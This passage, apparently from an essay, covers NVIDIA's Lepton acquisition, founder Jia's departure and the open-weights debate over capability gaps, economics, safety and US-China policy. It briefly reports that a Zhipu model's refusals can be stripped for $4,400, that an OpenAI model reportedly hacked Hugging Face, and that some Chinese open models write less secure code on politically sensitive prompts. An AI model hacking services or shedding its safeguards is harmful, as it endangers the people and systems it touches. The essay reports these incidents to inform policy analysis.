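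NVIDIA did scale back its wider cloud plans. Around the end of 2025, TechRadar cited reports that the company had moved DGX Cloud into its main engineering organisation and would use it mostly for its own work on open-source models. The service had reportedly struggled to find customers, and some insiders thought chief executive Jensen Huang feared competing with the cloud companies that buy NVIDIA's chips. A spokesperson said that DGX Cloud had always been "a pilot project" and that NVIDIA would keep investing in it.

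On 8 June 2026, Hyperbolic welcomed Jia as an adviser and described his NVIDIA role as his most recent job. Hyperbolic's stated aim, to make the world's GPU computing power "unified, productive, and liquid", is close to Lepton's original one. 智东西 reports that SemiAnalysis, in a post on X on 29 June, guessed that Jia left because DGX Cloud Lepton had not been the commercial success Huang had hoped for.

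SemiAnalysis also blamed NVIDIA's product management. According to 虎嗅网's account of the post, engineers spent their time on colour schemes and login screens while multi-tenancy, which lets several customers share machines safely, remained unsolved. An unnamed cloud partner said Lepton had solved every GPU cloud problem except the hardest.

The dispute over open source is the least certain part of the story. 虎嗅网 says that NVIDIA promised at the time of the purchase to open-source Lepton's core platform in 2026, and describes Huang's veto as an inference by SemiAnalysis. 智东西 describes a plan to release the code before 2026 and attributes the veto to outside speculation. If the deadline was the end of 2026, NVIDIA still had six months left when news of Jia's departure broke, so the missing code did not prove that anyone had cancelled the release.

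梦晨 offers a plausible motive for a veto. Lepton's scheduler decides which machine runs each job, and competitors could adapt an open version to manage chips that NVIDIA doesn't make. NVIDIA has no such conflict over open-weight models, which create demand for its chips. Huang publicly backed them in July, as Feng reports in *Jensen Huang's First-Ever Tweet Backs Open-Weight Models*. But this motive is not evidence that Huang cancelled the release, or that Jia left because of it.

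虎嗅网 asked Jia to confirm the departure but got no direct answer before publication. Its article treats the timing as a sign of determination, since founders usually earn their shares over three or four years after a sale. It also acknowledges that Jia may have negotiated full payment within a year, which would make leaving after 14 months unremarkable. Open Source For You's headline presents the dispute as the cause, which goes beyond the evidence.

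Lepton's sale to NVIDIA exposed a weakness in the advice to rely on someone else's platform. Lepton's customers could take their open-weight models to another host, but not the scheduler and management system, because Lepton had kept that code closed. Once NVIDIA owned the code, only NVIDIA could decide whether to maintain, change or withdraw it.

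## How the case fares in the debate over releasing weights

Lepton's customers at least kept their models when the company changed hands. But a company that follows Jia's advice will also want newer models, so it depends on developers who keep releasing weights and on governments that let them. Jia has spoken about how good open models can get and how hard it is to fund training, but his 2024 talks barely touch on safety or national policy.

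### Whether open models can keep up

In the March 2024 talk that Wallstreetcn published, Jia expected open models to keep trailing closed ones, performing at around the level of GPT-3.5 when closed models reach GPT-4. GPT-3.5 powered ChatGPT at its launch in November 2022, so this comparison put open models up to sixteen months behind.

Open-weight models still trail closed ones, but by much less time than before. Epoch AI, an independent research group, found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The difference averaged 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's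 Ergo was 177.

Observers disagree about whether open models will match closed ones. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up". Figures from Mozilla, based on data from the evaluator METR, suggest that they will draw level. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Closed models lead by about 4.4 months, a factor of 1.74 in task length, so open models would draw level in about eleven months if both trends held. The date is very sensitive to the doubling times. If the open models' doubling time were 4.5 months, they would need about twenty months.

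A single figure for the lag also leaves out differences between skills. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a longer lag in cyber capabilities than Epoch AI found overall. Artzi (2026) calls public benchmarks "a very poor measure" of what models can do in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*.

The gap hardly matters for many business tasks. Suppose an open model gets each step of a job right 95 percent of the time and a closed model 99 percent. If the job is a single step, such as sending a support ticket to the right department, a company may decide that the difference isn't worth paying for. If the job has twenty steps and nobody corrects mistakes along the way, the open model finishes it correctly 36 percent of the time and the closed one 82 percent. Mozilla's comparison fits this pattern, in that either kind of model can handle tasks of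 under eight hours, but closed models lead on longer ones.

Open models can also do a wider range of work than before. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Jia's advice to move specialised products to open models therefore holds up better now than when he gave it, even though a gap remains, as he predicted.

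### Who pays for training

Jia stayed out of the model business because he thought each generation of models had only about a year to earn back its training cost, a problem for open and closed developers alike. He was also concerned that model companies were paying chip makers with venture capital instead of customers' payments, which would normally cover the hardware, and that investors might eventually expect ten times their money back. He thought the market could support three to five model makers. He didn't discuss why a company under such pressure would give its weights away.

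In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to estimate what model developers gain by releasing weights. They studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model 0, 0.5 or 1 on its weights, licence, data, architecture, fine-tuning and inference, then averaged the scores to measure its openness. They measured demand by counting how many developers built on each model each month on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

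Their calculation assumes that a developer makes a model more open until the next small step costs as much as it brings in:

marginal cost of openness = φ × short-run gain + ν × long-run gain

In the short run, the developer gains extra users, each worth φ to it, for example through hosting sales. In the long run, it can learn from what users build and make a better next model. The value of that improvement depends on ν.

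Openness attracted more users to a typical model, but the effect shrank as quality rose. It turned negative above about 0.43 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, where the median was 0.17, perhaps because few users could run the best models on their own machines. A hundred additional downstream developers were associated with an improvement of about 0.05 in the next model, but this estimate is shaky because it comes from only 62 pairs of successive models.

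Jamison and Yu had no direct measure of the cost of openness, so they inferred it by choosing the cost curve that best reproduced how open the developers had made their models. They then calculated how much of that cost each benefit could account for. Short-run benefits accounted for less than half. Among the four main developers, only Qwen showed a clear short-run return, which makes sense because Alibaba also sells cloud services.

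The result depends heavily on the assumption that developers choose well. If short-run gains can't explain a release, the model attributes the rest to future gains, so it would count a release made by mistake or with government money as a long-term investment. The calculation is also inconsistent, because its first stage sets φ at 2.5 and its second estimates it at 0.03. The method became unstable when Jamison and Yu tried to reconcile the two values. The paper offers a plausible reason for releasing weights but doesn't show that doing so is profitable.

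The "cost" covers losses such as imitation by rivals, but not the training bill, which a developer owes whether or not it releases the weights. Jia's problem therefore adds to the one Jamison and Yu describe. A reward that arrives with the next model is worth little to a developer that can't afford to train that model.

State support may be covering the difference. In a November 2026 report, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, write that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Artzi also thinks state support is likely but warns that outsiders can't measure it. If the support ended, companies could keep the weights they had already downloaded, but they might have to pay more for the next generation or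 do without it. The chairmen also cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

### Whether release is safe

A closed provider can watch for suspicious requests, suspend an account and repair a safeguard for every customer at once, but a developer that has released its weights can do none of this for copies on other people's machines.

Garbarino and Moolenaar support the case for caution with recent evidence. In September 2026, an American AI developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the chairmen's report, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), it costs $4,400 to cut the Zhipu model's refusal rate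 from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. Jia expected a company to spend about that much on its first trial of a closed model.

The chairmen also describe attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. Public reports say the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals use open models, but not that restricting them to closed models would have prevented the attacks. The same report says Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American closed models, so account checks can fail too.

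The strongest reply comes from companies that signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July open letter. They concede that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can also be breached, misused, or fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They also argue that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. With open weights, many more people can look for flaws, and defenders can run capable models themselves.

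Recent events give this reply some support. Artzi mentions an incident in which an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, so keeping weights private doesn't prevent serious failures. Yet Artzi also sees an advantage in having a company to hold responsible, as Hugging Face did. Independent researchers have found that some open Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Researchers can also run such tests through an API, but with the weights they can repeat them on a copy that the developer can't change.

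The argument about defence depends on timing. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate that the best open models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber capabilities. During those months, organisations with access to the best closed models can find and fix their weaknesses. Organisations without access have to wait for a comparable open model, which attackers get on the same day.

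Because a mistaken release is permanent, the case for caution is strongest for the most capable models and much weaker for a 7-billion-parameter model that summarises financial reports. A rule that restricted only the most dangerous releases would leave much of Jia's original advice intact.

### What the typewriter comparison leaves open

Jia came closest to the safety debate in a September 2024 comparison of language models to Chinese typewriters, whose trays grouped characters that often occur in pairs. The character *zhong*, for example, sat near the characters that follow it in the words for "China" and "central". Jia used the comparison to explain why models can give reasonable answers and still be "relatively silly", and why developers have to guard against invented facts.

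The comparison describes a model's output correctly but explains little about how the model computes it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs, and a computer can count how often each one occurs. But there are about 10^47 possible sequences of ten tokens, so almost every long passage is new and no table of counts could cover them all. To predict the next token well, a model has to learn patterns that also work on text it has never seen. If the text is a computer program, those patterns include how programs work.

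Token prediction can also have effects that a typewriter can't, because a company can connect a model to software that runs its output as commands. The Zhipu model writes cyberattacks one token at a time, the same way another model writes a polite reply to a customer, so judging the danger requires testing what a model can do and considering who might use it. Jia didn't claim otherwise, and his comparison isn't evidence that he considers open release safe.

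### Two views of the national interest

NVIDIA, Microsoft and 23 other companies and groups published the letter on 24 July, and more than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August. The signatories argue that American leadership depends on spreading AI throughout the economy, and that open weights help by lowering costs and preventing dependence on one supplier. They ask policymakers to expand access to computing power, invest in shared data and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it by September.

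The letter lists only organisations, so Jia's name does not appear on it. NVIDIA signed, but 虎嗅网 had carried the report of Jia's departure almost a month earlier. Hyperbolic, which Jia advises, also signed, but Intent Lab is not on the list. An adviser may disagree with a company, so none of this shows Jia's own position.

Garbarino and Moolenaar see the kind of adoption Jia encouraged as a threat. Their report confirms much of his commercial case, finding that companies choose Chinese open models for their cost, performance and ease of customisation. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American infrastructure. One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day, and a fine-tuned model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Keeping the models in the United States limits what data can reach China, but it doesn't remove behaviour the developer trained into them.

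The chairmen compare these models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The evidence from DoorDash only partly supports the comparison. The company had deployed 25 Chinese model families. It said that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately.

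Their concern about tracing models is better supported. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified it. Customers who don't know which model a product is built on can't assess the risks that come from that model.

The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists an American open-weight initiative among the chairmen's 12 recommendations, and DoorDash signed the July letter. But the chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A company in those markets could still follow Jia's advice, but it would have a poorer choice of models. In the ranking the committees used, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

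They also differ over distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. The signatories call it a legitimate technique and want narrow rules against unlawful copying. The chairmen cite US agencies that accuse six Chinese developers of doing it on an industrial scale. If the agencies are right, the open models' prices are low partly because closed developers paid for some of the development. Artzi notes that some people doubt the accusations.

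### How much sellers' interests matter

Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, sees self-interest on every side of the debate. Open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. NVIDIA gains when many companies train and run models but none is big enough to design its own chips. Academics, including Artzi by his own admission, need open models for their research.

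A company's interests don't reliably predict its position. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* identified OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies with most to gain from a crackdown. Within days, Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google had signed the letter. Their signatures may reflect real support, or an easy way to look supportive while they sell mostly closed models.

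A seller's motive is a good reason to check a claim but a poor reason to reject it. Anyone with the weights can test how much it costs to remove a safeguard, so it matters little who reported the figure. Motive should count for more when outsiders have to rely on a seller's judgement, as with NVIDIA's warnings about regulation or a closed developer's view of which models are too dangerous to release. The signatories' admission that they can't recall released weights is more credible because it hurts their case. So is the chairmen's finding that Chinese models are cheap and work well. The chairmen sell no models, but they have political reasons to stress a Chinese threat, and part of their evidence is classified.
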